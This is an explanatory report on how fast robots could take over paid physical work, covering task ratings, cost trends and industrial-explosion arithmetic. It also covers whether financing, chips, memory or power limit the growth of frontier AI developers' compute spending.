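The robots that already do paid work mostly move about or pick things up. A robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off course without harm, but one reaching for a glass will miss it if it is off by that much. Warehouses also suit robots because a company can arrange the space around the machine. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles thousands of kinds of item at close to human speed, but it works in an area without people and can barely move from its spot. By contrast, the best furniture-building robot could only position one kind of plank, and a person drove in the screws.

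Robots in the review were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't think speed is the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But in that time, a robot that is three times slower than a person does only 6 hours and 40 minutes of human work, and one that is ten times slower does two hours. To match a person's eight-hour day, the robot can be at most two and a half times slower. Many robots also can't work for 20 hours without recharging, since the best four-legged ones run for about two hours on a charge.

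They think a bigger problem is transfer, or whether a skill carries over to new objects and places. Most developers had trained and demonstrated a robot on one task in one setting. The exceptions were folding and tidying. Physical Intelligence's robots folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home they had never been in, and tidied bedrooms in new homes after training on data from about 104 others, though they often failed on the first try. Nobody had tested whether a robot that can load one dishwasher can also load another that is nearly full, or handle plates with dried-on food.

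Poor reliability limits home robots more than their price does. Rivière and Denain think that a robot able to do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would find a large market at around $20,000, the price 1X already asks for its NEO. Robots fail at 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field cited in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). That rate depends heavily on which tasks are tested. DYNA Robotics' machines, for example, folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% were good enough.

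Robots have also improved since the winter. In an article also called *Physical AI* (2026), the investor Chamath Palihapitiya cites a result from the robot maker Figure. Adding video of people to its robot's training raised the share of tasks the robot finished in 30 unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%. If other testers find the same, some of February's ratings are already out of date.

### Work that robots can do, but not cheaply

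Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), published on 30 September, covers paid work across the whole US economy. The researchers took about 19,000 tasks from some 900 occupations and used Claude to rate how well today's robots can do each one. The ratings had four levels:

1. Robots cannot do the task anywhere.
2. They can do it only in a place designed for robots, such as an assembly line.
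3. They can do it in a fairly orderly place where people also work, such as a warehouse.
4. They can do it in a changing and unpredictable place, such as a street.

The main result is that robots can do work that fills 34% of US working hours. This is because physical tasks take up 46% of working hours and robots can do 74% of that work in at least one of the three settings, according to the Korean news article *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026). But according to Palihapitiya, about two thirds of the 34% is possible only in places built for robots. That leaves roughly 11% of working hours that robots could take over in places they share with people.

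Epoch AI's ratings appear much less favorable, since robots had done only four of the 14 tasks outside the laboratory. The two studies measured different things. Anthropic weighted tasks by paid hours, so driving and carrying boxes count heavily and families' own housework is left out. Anthropic also gave robots credit for tasks they can do only on an assembly line, whereas Rivière and Denain required them to cope with new surroundings. Both studies found robots weak in the same areas. Anthropic's researchers found that robots can do little of a nurse's or general repairer's work even in highly controlled places.

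Robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of working hours, which is less than a hundredth of the work robots can do. About 160 million people have jobs in the US, so 0.3% is the work of roughly half a million people.

According to *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (Nakamura, 2026), the researchers estimated the total yearly cost of buying, installing, maintaining, powering and supervising enough robots to do one person's work, and compared it with the cost of the person. These are much the same items as in the hourly cost formula, so the estimate depends on a robot's speed and supervision as well as its price.

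Packing is one of the few jobs in which robots can compete, and they can do 97% of its tasks. Welding is more typical. A robot with a camera can make the weld, but a welder also lines up heavy parts, climbs to awkward places and inspects the result. Each of these tasks needs extra equipment, and automating the whole job would cost about five times as much as employing the welder.

### How soon robots could undercut people

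According to Anthropic, the 0.3% would take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices kept falling as they have in the past, by about 3% a year. For that to happen, costs have to fall by about 70%. If costs fall by a fraction r each year, a total fall of d takes

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − r)

years. Anthropic's fastest scenario has costs falling up to four times faster, or 12% a year. The formula gives these times:

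| Fall in cost | Working hours for which robots would be cheaper | Time at 3% a year | Time at 12% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | | |
| 20% | 0.8% | 7 years | 2 years |
| 70% | 10% | 40 years | 9 years |

The forecast of 40 years is therefore right if the cost falls steadily by 3% a year. The first 20% reduction makes very little difference, because there are very few tasks for which robots come close to matching people on price. Automating all of the welder's work would require the cost to fall by 80%, which would take 53 years at the slow rate and almost 13 at the fast one.

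If costs fell 12% a year from now on, robots would reach the 10% mark around 2036, but the fastest scenario gets there only around 2040. This is probably because costs in that scenario fall "up to" four times faster, so the rate of decline rises gradually to 12% instead of jumping there. For example, six years of 3% declines followed by eight years of 12% declines would cut costs by 70% between 2026 and 2040.

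There is good reason to doubt the trend itself, because it describes robot prices while engineers programmed most robots by hand, and better software can lower the cost of a robot's work without changing the robot's price. In the earlier expensive case, making the robot as fast as a person cut the cost of replacing an hour of human work by 67%. A company that achieved this in practice would get almost all of the 70% reduction from one software improvement.

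Hardware costs also tend to fall as companies make more robots, not simply as time passes. If robots in general got cheaper as Unitree's robot dogs did, by about 16% each time production doubled, a 70% fall would take about seven doublings, or 120 times as many robots. A small industry could grow that much in well under 40 years, or it could fail to find enough buyers.

The study also found that, over the long term, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work that was still beyond them. At that rate, it would take 34 years to halve the quarter of physical work they cannot do today. But robotics may now be moving faster. Scientific American reported that robots completed most of Benjie Holson's test for humanoids within months.

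The present-day figures are uncertain too. The researchers used Claude to analyse the jobs and estimate the working time, the robots' abilities and the costs, and Nakamura points out that they did not measure these in workplaces. In some cases Claude inferred what a robot can do from similar work. If Claude is mistaken about robots, the same mistake could affect every step. The table above shows that if the true costs are 20% lower than estimated, robots are cheaper for 0.8% of working hours today instead of 0.3%, which hardly changes the conclusion. If the true costs are 70% lower, robots have already reached the 10% mark. An error that large is possible, since published estimates of a robot's hourly cost differ by far more.

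The calculation also assumes that wages and the content of jobs stay the same. General AI might change both. If software took over office work and office workers looked for physical jobs instead, wages for physical work could fall, and robots would have to get even cheaper to compete. If AI made the economy grow quickly, employers might instead bid up wages for physical work such as roof repair.

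### How physical work could cap output

If people still have to do most physical work, the amount they can do may limit how much an economy can produce, even with unlimited intelligence. Suppose a building firm with five planners and five builders finishes ten houses a year, and AI then takes over all the planning at no cost. The firm still finishes ten houses a year if the planners leave, or 20 if they learn to build as well as the others. A smarter AI cannot get the firm past 20 unless it finds a way for people to build faster.

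If people must still do a share s of the work, and all workers move to that share, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/s. Physical tasks take up 46% of US working hours, so if people still did all of them, output could reach at most 2.2 times today's level. If robots took over a tenth of all working hours, leaving people with 36%, the limit would rise to 2.8. If robots did everything they can already do, people would be left with 12% and the limit would be 8.3. Each additional tenth of working hours that robots take over raises the limit by more than the last, so robots become more valuable to the economy as they do more of the work.

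This version assumes that physical and intellectual work combine in fixed proportions, as if every house needed the same amount of each. In practice one can often replace the other to some extent. A good planner saves the builders some trips and mistakes. A common way to allow for this is

output = 1 / (0.54/I + 0.46/P),

where I is the amount of intellectual work, P is the amount of physical work, and all three quantities are multiples of today's. (The weights are the shares of working hours. Shares of pay would give intellectual work more weight.) If I grows without limit and P stays at 1, output still cannot rise above 1/0.46, or 2.2. If the two kinds of work replace each other more easily, economists often use I^0.54 × P^0.46 instead, which has no limit.

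This is what happens when AI supplies 100 times as much intellectual work and the amount of physical work stays the same:

| How easily one kind of work replaces the other | Output compared with today |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.0 times |
| With difficulty | 2.1 times |
| Fairly easily | 12 times |

Much of the disagreement about general AI and growth is about which row is closest to the truth. The history of farming suggests one of the upper two. Machines greatly reduced the labour needed to grow food, but people did not eat proportionally more. They spent a smaller share of their income on food, and most of their spending moved to things that still took a lot of labour.

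Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* uses a more detailed model that treats each job as a bundle of tasks. AI automates some of a nurse's tasks, helps with others and leaves some unchanged. In this model, US output in January 2030 would be $33.6 trillion without AI and $44.4 trillion, or 32% more, in the most extreme scenario (Brown 2026, *How AI might reshape the economy*). That scenario would mean growth of about 9% a year from 2026 instead of 2%, which is extraordinary for a rich country. Still, output would be only a third higher, and some people expect general AI to multiply it. Four years is a short time for businesses to reorganise around any new technology, so expensive robots need not be the reason for the difference.

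### Hands without robots

General AI can do physical work by instructing people. With a phone camera and an earpiece, a beginner could repair a boiler while an AI looked at the parts, chose the next step and checked the result. This raises P in the formula above, and so raises the limit on output. If such instructions made physical workers 50% more productive, the limit would rise from 2.2 to 3.3 times today's output. Office workers replaced by AI could also take up physical work. If all of them did, P would more than double and the limit would reach 4.7 times today's output, or 7.1 times with the 50% improvement.

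In practice the gains would be smaller. Many people could not or would not move from office work to construction, and some would live too far from the work. Instructions are also only part of learning a skill. Someone told exactly how to weld a pipe still needs weeks of practice to keep the torch steady, and practising on a gas main would be dangerous. Jobs that depend mostly on knowing what to do, such as finding a fault, should gain more than jobs that depend on manual skill.

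Another reply is that much valuable work is not physical. Anthropic estimates that robots or language models could affect about 80% of working time. Subtracting the 34% that robots can do leaves at least 46% that language models could affect without robots. The results of intellectual work can also spread without much labour. For example, a better railway schedule lets the same trains and drivers carry more passengers.

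This has limits too. A promising drug has to go through trials in patients, and a new battery has to survive years of charging. And when AI makes some kind of intellectual work almost free, people spend a smaller share of their money on it. Someone might get excellent legal advice for a few cents, for example, but still pay a person to mend the roof. Measured output may then grow slowly even though people are much better off.

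### Robots that build robots

The most ambitious reply is that robots would not stay expensive once general AI existed. AI could design better robots, write their software and plan their factories. The robots would then build more robots and the factories, power stations and chips they need. More robots could build the next batch faster, and growth would continue until some input ran out. People who expect this call it an industrial explosion.

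Whether the process takes off depends on how much work it takes to make a robot. Let H be the hours of robot work needed to make one, counting everything from the mine to the final assembly. Each robot works U hours a year and lasts L years, and a share f of all robot work goes into making robots. The number of robots then grows each year by

fU/H − 1/L,

where 1/L is the share that wears out. Suppose that each robot works 6,000 hours a year and lasts three years, and that half of the work goes into making more of them:

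| Robot hours needed to make one robot | Growth in a year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 217% | 7 months |
| 3,600 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| 6,000 | 17% | 4.5 years |
| 9,000 | 0% | Never |

If each robot took 9,000 hours of robot work to make, robots could only just replace the ones that wore out. The price of a robot gives a very rough estimate of the hours actually needed. If all of a $30,000 price went to wages of $25 an hour along the supply chain, making the robot takes 1,200 hours of human work. Robots working at a third of human speed would need 3,600 hours, so their number would double in less than two years. This estimate could be too low because many people in the supply chain earn much less than $25 an hour, or too high because part of the price is profit. Still, on these figures an industrial explosion is at least arithmetically possible, even with slow robots.

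It does require robots to do all of the work, which they cannot do yet. If people still had to do a tenth of it, the same workforce could support at most ten times as much production, for the same reason that the building firm was limited to 20 houses. Repair is the obvious weak point, because factory machines break down constantly and general repair is one of the jobs that Anthropic rates as hardest for robots. Amazon says its next generation of robotic warehouses will need 30% more people in some roles, according to Palihapitiya's *Physical AI*.

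Supporters can answer that a new factory doesn't have to be designed for human hands. Its owners can lay cables where a machine can reach them and fit parts that come out as one block, so that a robot replaces the whole block instead of searching behind a panel for a loose screw. An economy that mainly makes robots also has little need for waiters or nurses, whose work is hard to automate for other reasons. The robots could be simple, too. Travis Kalanick, who runs the industrial AI company Atoms, thinks humanoids suit small jobs in places built for people, and that industry needs machines built for one job. This fits Anthropic's finding that robots can do most of their work only in places designed for them.

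Robots would need only modest amounts of bulk material. A hundred million humanoids of 70 kilograms each would weigh 7 million tonnes, about a twentieth of the weight of the cars the world builds in a year. But robots also need precise gears, strong magnets and advanced chips, which few factories make. A new mine often takes more than ten years to open, and a chip factory takes several. Better planning would shorten some of that time, but concrete would still need time to set and governments would still want to inspect the site.

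Testing takes time as well. Engineers cannot tell from theory alone whether a new joint will last five years. They can run it day and night under heavy loads to find out, but that might take months. Any flaw they miss will be in every robot the factory makes. Makers of robots that work around the public would also have to prove that the robots are safe, as makers of driverless cars have had to. Anthropic lists regulation and people's preferences among the barriers that would remain even if robots were cheap.

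Robot production is also starting from a low level. In October 2026, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla had begun early production on a line designed to make a million Optimus robots a year. Palihapitiya calculates that at full speed the line would match the world's 2025 sales of full-size humanoids in under three days, which implies sales of about 8,000. If production doubled every year from that 2025 level, it would reach a million a year in 2032. The total number built would pass 74 million during 2038, enough to do all the physical work that people in the US are now paid to do if each robot did as much as one worker.

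Thirteen doublings in a row would be very unusual for a manufacturing industry. Unitree's sales of humanoids did grow more than twelvefold in 2025, but the company started from a few hundred robots, and growth from such a small base doesn't have to wait for new mines to open.

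## Is lack of money slowing general AI?

Robots remain expensive, but progress towards general AI depends on software, which developers have improved largely by using more compute every year. Since 2018, several researchers have predicted that this compute would soon cost too much. At the end of 2026, the leading developers can still raise the money, and shortages of chips, memory and power slow them more than a lack of money does. But their spending is growing so fast that it will have to slow within a few years.

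### Earlier forecasts of a limit

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years, or about tenfold a year. The company expected cost to end this growth eventually, but thought the limit was still far away because the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) calculated how soon the largest AI training runs would become too expensive to fund. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, had cost about $10 million, and that the cost of the largest run was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, even allowing for cheaper chips. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one run, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output, the same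 share as the Manhattan Project at its peak.

Going from $10 million to $20 billion takes 3.3 tenfold increases, so companies would reach their limit in about four years and the government in five or six. Much better chips might add three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most, unless the economy changed drastically.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extended the same trend using Google's rental prices and compared the results with some famous projects:

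| Date | Cost of the largest training run, if the trend continued |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, as much as the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion, as much as a year of the Apollo programme, as a share of US output |
| June 2026 | More than the entire output of the US |

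Even if chips became cheaper, so that a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser also doubted that enough chips would exist, since by the end of 2025 a single training run would need every AI chip in the world's cloud data centers for three years. They thought passing results between thousands of chips would cause congestion too. They expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it had not broken already.

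By 2020, training compute had fallen behind its earlier trend. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train. (One petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.) GPT-3 used only twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had almost three years before, and less than a fifth of what the trend implied. Lohn and Musser put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $4.6 million, so the trend broke long before anyone reached Carey's limits.

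Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, used about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. If Carey's trend had held, someone would have done a run that size before the end of 2021. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that the cost of the final training run grew about threefold a year across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, a rate developers could sustain for much longer.

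Carey, Lohn and Musser were therefore right that the growth they described could not last. But AI kept improving with slower growth, and ideas about what was unaffordable also changed. Amazon alone plans capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026. That sum is spread over many data centers, but it is more than Carey thought the US government could spend on a single training run.

Another argument was that each improvement needs much more compute. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,058 research papers. It found that compute grew with about the ninth power of performance on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Halving the number of errors therefore took about 2⁹, or 512, times as much compute.

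Theory suggests that the cost of reducing error rises more slowly than this, though still steeply. Halving the error takes at least four times as many examples, and the model has to grow in proportion. Training cost depends on the number of examples multiplied by the size of the model, so it rises at least 16-fold.

When Thompson and colleagues wrote, the best ImageNet models had an error rate of 11.5% and cost about $1 million to train. They projected that reaching 5% would cost about $100 billion, and reaching 1% would cost 10²⁰ dollars, roughly a million times the world's yearly output. They didn't expect anyone to pay this, and concluded that progress would stall unless researchers found much more efficient methods.

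Researchers have found more efficient methods, and the price of a given ability has fallen several-fold a year. Developers have also been willing to spend much more. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together now spend $100 billion on capital expenditure in about six weeks. None of them would spend that much to label pictures slightly better, but they might spend it on a model that does more of their customers' work. The calculation gives the cost of an improvement, but whether that cost is too high depends on how much the improvement earns.

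Brooks had made a broader complaint in 2019 in *A Better Lesson*, his reply to the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton had argued that using more computation had always beaten building in human knowledge. Brooks answered that developers should consider the "total cost of any solution", including the people who design the networks and prepare the data. He also noted that chips were improving more slowly. Some computer architects told him that the computation on a single chip now took 20 years to double instead of one.

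AI chips have done better than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth in their computation per dollar at about 30% a year, which doubles it in less than three years. But Brooks's point about power still applies to robots. He wrote that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20, and a walking robot has to carry its own battery.

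### What the leading developers earn and spend

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025.

Customers now pay for much of this. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, estimate that the two companies' combined revenue rose from a rate of $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Technology companies that already earn more than $1 billion a year very rarely even double their revenue in a year. (The total is slightly flattering, because Anthropic counts the full price when a customer buys through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its own share.)

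The accounts Anthropic had to publish before selling shares to the public show revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. Quarterly revenue growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the loss to $5 billion of compute that Anthropic rented on expensive short-term contracts. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve with its long-term contracts, so it paid extra for chips it could use immediately. A company short of money would probably have rented less.

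Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of future purchases and leases, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its revenue continues to grow a great deal.

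Investors were still willing to back Anthropic. It raised about $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, the largest initial public offering on record, according to AP. That would pay for about two years of compute at the company's third-quarter rate, or much less if the bill keeps growing.

### How Anthropic got $50 billion of equipment

In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centers in the US. It could not have paid for this itself. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans behind the plan, of which Anthropic borrowed none directly. About $34.5 billion was for Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and the arrangement works like this:

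1. Anthropic signs a five-year lease for the chips, which promises a steady stream of payments.
2. A company created only for this deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors and buys the chips. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lenders.
3. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages, as the chips arrive. The debt therefore never gets far ahead of the equipment.
4. Anthropic pays its rent to AI XPV Platform, which uses it to pay interest and repay the loans.
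5. If Anthropic stops paying, the chips serve as collateral, meaning that the lenders have a claim on them. Broadcom, which gains when Google's chips sell, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. If the sale raises too little, Broadcom covers most of the remaining loss.

The lenders chose between three kinds of loan:

| Loan | Amount | Interest rate | Repayment after a default |
|---|---|---|---|
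| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Before B, with Broadcom's guarantee |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B, with Broadcom's guarantee |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2, with no guarantee |

The A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B lenders do, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Part of that saving comes from the A2 lenders' place in the repayment order, so the guarantee is worth somewhat less.

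If Anthropic stopped paying while the whole $34.5 billion was outstanding, and the chips sold for $10 billion, that money would go to the A1 and A2 lenders. Broadcom would pay the remaining $20 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would lose all of their $4.5 billion. If the chips were worthless, Broadcom would pay its reported maximum of $29 billion.

The buildings are financed in a similar way. At five sites, separate companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of power for computers. The company Fluidstack rents the finished buildings, and its rent repays the loans. Fluidstack supplies the space to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the loss. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay to end it. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf,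 the site's developer.

Google's guarantees at Lake Mariner take effect only when each lease starts, so they do not protect lenders from construction delays. TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings, and Epoch AI suggests that part of the loan's 7.75% interest rate covers the risk of delays.

These loans are the basis for Epoch AI's view that money is not the immediate limit. Most were arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026, so lenders were willing to take a risk on the company when it was much smaller, and the B lenders did so without a guarantee.

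The case is a good test of whether lenders will take this kind of risk, but a weaker guide to how much of it they will take. The guarantees move losses to companies that depend on the same industry. If demand for AI collapsed, Anthropic might be unable to pay, and AI chips would lose much of their resale value. Broadcom would have to pay out just as its own sales fell. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the guarantor is most likely to be in trouble when the lenders need it.

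The size of the guarantees is also a problem. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone hope to use the same method for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by the end of 2028. If each gigawatt needed a guarantee as large as the first, the total would approach $580 billion. Lenders would have to accept weaker guarantees or find more guarantors. Epoch AI expects more institutions to lend if the first loans perform well, which would make later deals larger and cheaper to finance.

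### Signs of strain

The biggest technology companies have long paid for data centers with cash from their other businesses, but by 2026 that cash was no longer enough. In the first nine months of the year, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together had capital expenditure of $556.9 billion, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*. Their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses brought in after paying everyday bills, was $542.9 billion. In figures going back to 2011, their combined capital expenditure had never before exceeded their operating cash flow.

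Epoch AI had projected this crossover from trends up to March 2026, when capital expenditure was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. If both rates continued from the 2026 figures, the five companies would need about $370 billion from savings or outside financing in 2027 and more than $1 trillion in 2028. Epoch AI warns that these trend lines are not forecasts, partly because the new data centers should bring in money.

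The companies have already changed how they use their cash. Ehsan reports that they cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion. Alphabet bought back no shares. It sold $12.4 billion of new ones and borrowed about $29 billion. Microsoft still covered its spending in the third quarter, with $18.6 billion left over, but it also sold $25 billion of bonds.

Investors disliked some of these results. Meta's shares fell 7% in a day, even though its sales beat expectations. Phillips (2026) writes in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that the AI boom depends on the "continued kindness of capital markets". Alphabet's shares then fell 12.6%, which Yicai calls their largest one-day fall since the company went public. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, according to The Next Web.

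A lower share price makes raising money more expensive. After a 12.6% fall, a company has to sell 14% more shares to raise the same sum, so its existing owners give up more of the business. If prices fall far enough, managers may decide that another data center isn't worth building.

For now the companies are financially strong. All five were profitable when Epoch AI did its analysis in June, and Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and investments it could easily sell. Their cloud businesses, which rent out computers, are growing fast. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year to almost $31 billion a quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Microsoft's customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of future business.

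Part of Alphabet's shortfall came from a $5.2 billion European Union fine and from building up stocks of chips to sell, rather than from data centers, according to Yicai. But the ratings agency S&P expects six large companies, including SpaceX, to have negative cash flow after investment in both 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by about 2029.

### Is money or hardware scarcer?

Prices help to show whether a shortage of money or of chips matters more. If buyers lacked money, chips would sit unsold and the cost of renting them would fall, whereas a chip shortage would push rents up and make customers queue.

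In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen by about 30% that year. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent data centers from xAI, one of its rivals. It also limited how much its paying customers could use its models at busy times. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars*, it scheduled its training around those hours to reduce costs.

Microsoft provides even clearer evidence, because it had money it could not spend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft lowered its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late.

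The shortage shifts between parts of the supply chain. An AI chip needs a processor, stacked layers of fast memory, and advanced packaging, which joins them closely together. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies memory and packaging as the bottlenecks in 2025, while factories could make enough processors. Memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components has grown from 52% to 63% since early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The chipmaker Intel was still short of packaging, memory and other parts in late 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026).

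The chips also need electricity. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim says gas turbine makers have had flat sales for a decade and cannot suddenly build many times more turbines. Memory companies want to expand but lack clean rooms, and the few firms that can build them are fully booked. More money could raise the price of next year's turbines without producing many more of them.

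The supply of chips, memory and powered buildings currently limits how fast the leading developers can move. Many others, including the university departments that Brooks worried about, are limited by money instead.

A sponsored article in The Information argues that capital is the real bottleneck. Executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and have to borrow heavily to buy them, say in it that lenders worry about how quickly chips lose value and how few large customers there are. These companies want cheaper loans, but their experience is relevant because they are much smaller than Microsoft. Even Lambda's finance chief says the trouble can be "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem". A data center takes years to build, while customers appear much faster.

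Financial caution also limits the supply of chips. Heim says that the chipmaker TSMC must use about 80% of a factory's capacity to avoid ruin, so it won't build one without firm orders. Its customers have the same fear. Axios quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, since a company that overestimated demand could go bankrupt. A shortage of chips today therefore partly results from caution some years ago. If investors become more cautious now, the effect on chip supply may not appear until 2028 or later.

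### Money for robots

Robot companies have much less to spend. In the first eleven months of 2026, venture capital funds put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robot start-ups, more than double the record set in 2025, according to Dealroom figures in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much on capital projects in about five days.

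The comparison leaves out what large companies spend on their own robots, such as Tesla's Optimus. It also leaves out robots with other shapes, such as self-driving cars. Waymo alone raised more than $12 billion in February. But even a generous estimate of the total would be small compared with the investment in data centers.

Money does not seem to be the main constraint on robot makers. Oana Jinga, a co-founder of the warehouse robot company Dexory, told Lichtenberg that the industry lacks the data to train its robots properly. At the earlier estimate of $59 for a usable hour of teleoperation, $12 billion would buy about 23,000 years of recordings, almost a quarter of Goldberg's 100,000-year gap. Start-ups must also pay for salaries and parts, and nobody could organise so many operators in a year. But the cost of the data is now within the range of what investors put into the field.

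Dexory sells the data its robots collect as they scan warehouse shelves, so Jinga has a commercial reason to stress its value. Her fellow founder Andrei Danescu says a demonstration is easy to put together, and that the real test is whether robots have worked at a hundred sites for a year or two. His point explains more about funding than hers does. Most humanoid companies would find it hard to borrow $30 billion because they can show lenders only a video, while software developers can show billions of dollars in sales.

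### How long can spending grow fourfold a year?

If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing at its recent rate, it would rise like this:

| Date | Yearly spending | Share of present US output |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | $40 billion | 0.1% |
| Late 2027 | $160 billion | 0.5% |
| Late 2028 | $640 billion | 2% |
| Late 2029 | $2.6 trillion | 8% |
| Late 2030 | $10.2 trillion | 31% |

One company could not spend a third of US output on compute, so this growth has to slow before the end of 2030. The time until spending reaches some limit is

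years = ln(limit / $40 billion) / ln 4.

Anthropic would reach a limit of 1% of US output, or about $330 billion, in a year and a half, and a limit of 10% in a little over three years. Raising the limit tenfold adds only 1.7 years, which is why Lohn and Musser found that their assumptions about prices hardly mattered.

Growth may slow sooner because of competition for chips. Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its compute. Epoch AI calculates that if they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

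Revenue sets another limit. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute cost about $10 billion and its revenue was $17 billion, so compute took 59% of revenue. Whether this share rises depends on which grows faster:

| Revenue growth | Compute spending overtakes revenue |
|---|---|
| Fourfold a year or more | Never |
| Threefold a year | After 1.8 years |
| Twofold a year | After 9 months |

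Even the third quarter's slower growth of 47% would multiply revenue by 4.7 if it continued for a year. That is enough to support the current growth in compute without relying more on lenders. But revenue growth has been slowing, and You and Bye think it usually slows as a company gets larger. If Anthropic's revenue only doubled in 2027, the company would have to slow its spending or raise much more money from investors.

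If compute stays at 59% of revenue, a company with a compute bill of $640 billion would need revenue of about $1.1 trillion, or 3% of US output. The whole market for generative AI was approaching $200 billion a year in August, according to You and Bye, so one company would have to earn more than five times as much as the entire industry does now. This is conceivable if AI takes over a fair amount of the world's office work. A bill of $10.2 trillion would require revenue of more than $17 trillion, over half of US output. No company could earn that unless AI had already made the economy much bigger.

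You and Bye try to work out which path AI is on. Revenue can grow because models get better or because more people start using existing ones. Growth from new users usually fades after a few years. They suspect that much of the jump in 2026 came from AI agents becoming good enough at programming in late 2025, which might be a single spurt. If other abilities, such as carrying out large projects or doing most office work, produce similar spurts, revenue could grow quickly for several more years. They calculate that if the leading developers' revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of the present world economy in about six years, though they don't consider this a reasonable forecast.

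### What a slowdown would do

If spending stopped growing, developers would still get more compute each year. The chips they already own would keep working, and they could add new and better ones with the same budget.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose that the computing power of new chips has grown 2.7-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025. Spending then stays flat, while chips improve by 30% a year. The total stock of compute would grow by 82% in the first year, 59% in the second and 48% in the third. After three years it would be 4.3 times as large as at the start. Had the earlier growth continued, it would have been almost 20 times as large. (This ignores old chips that wear out, so the real growth would be a little slower.)

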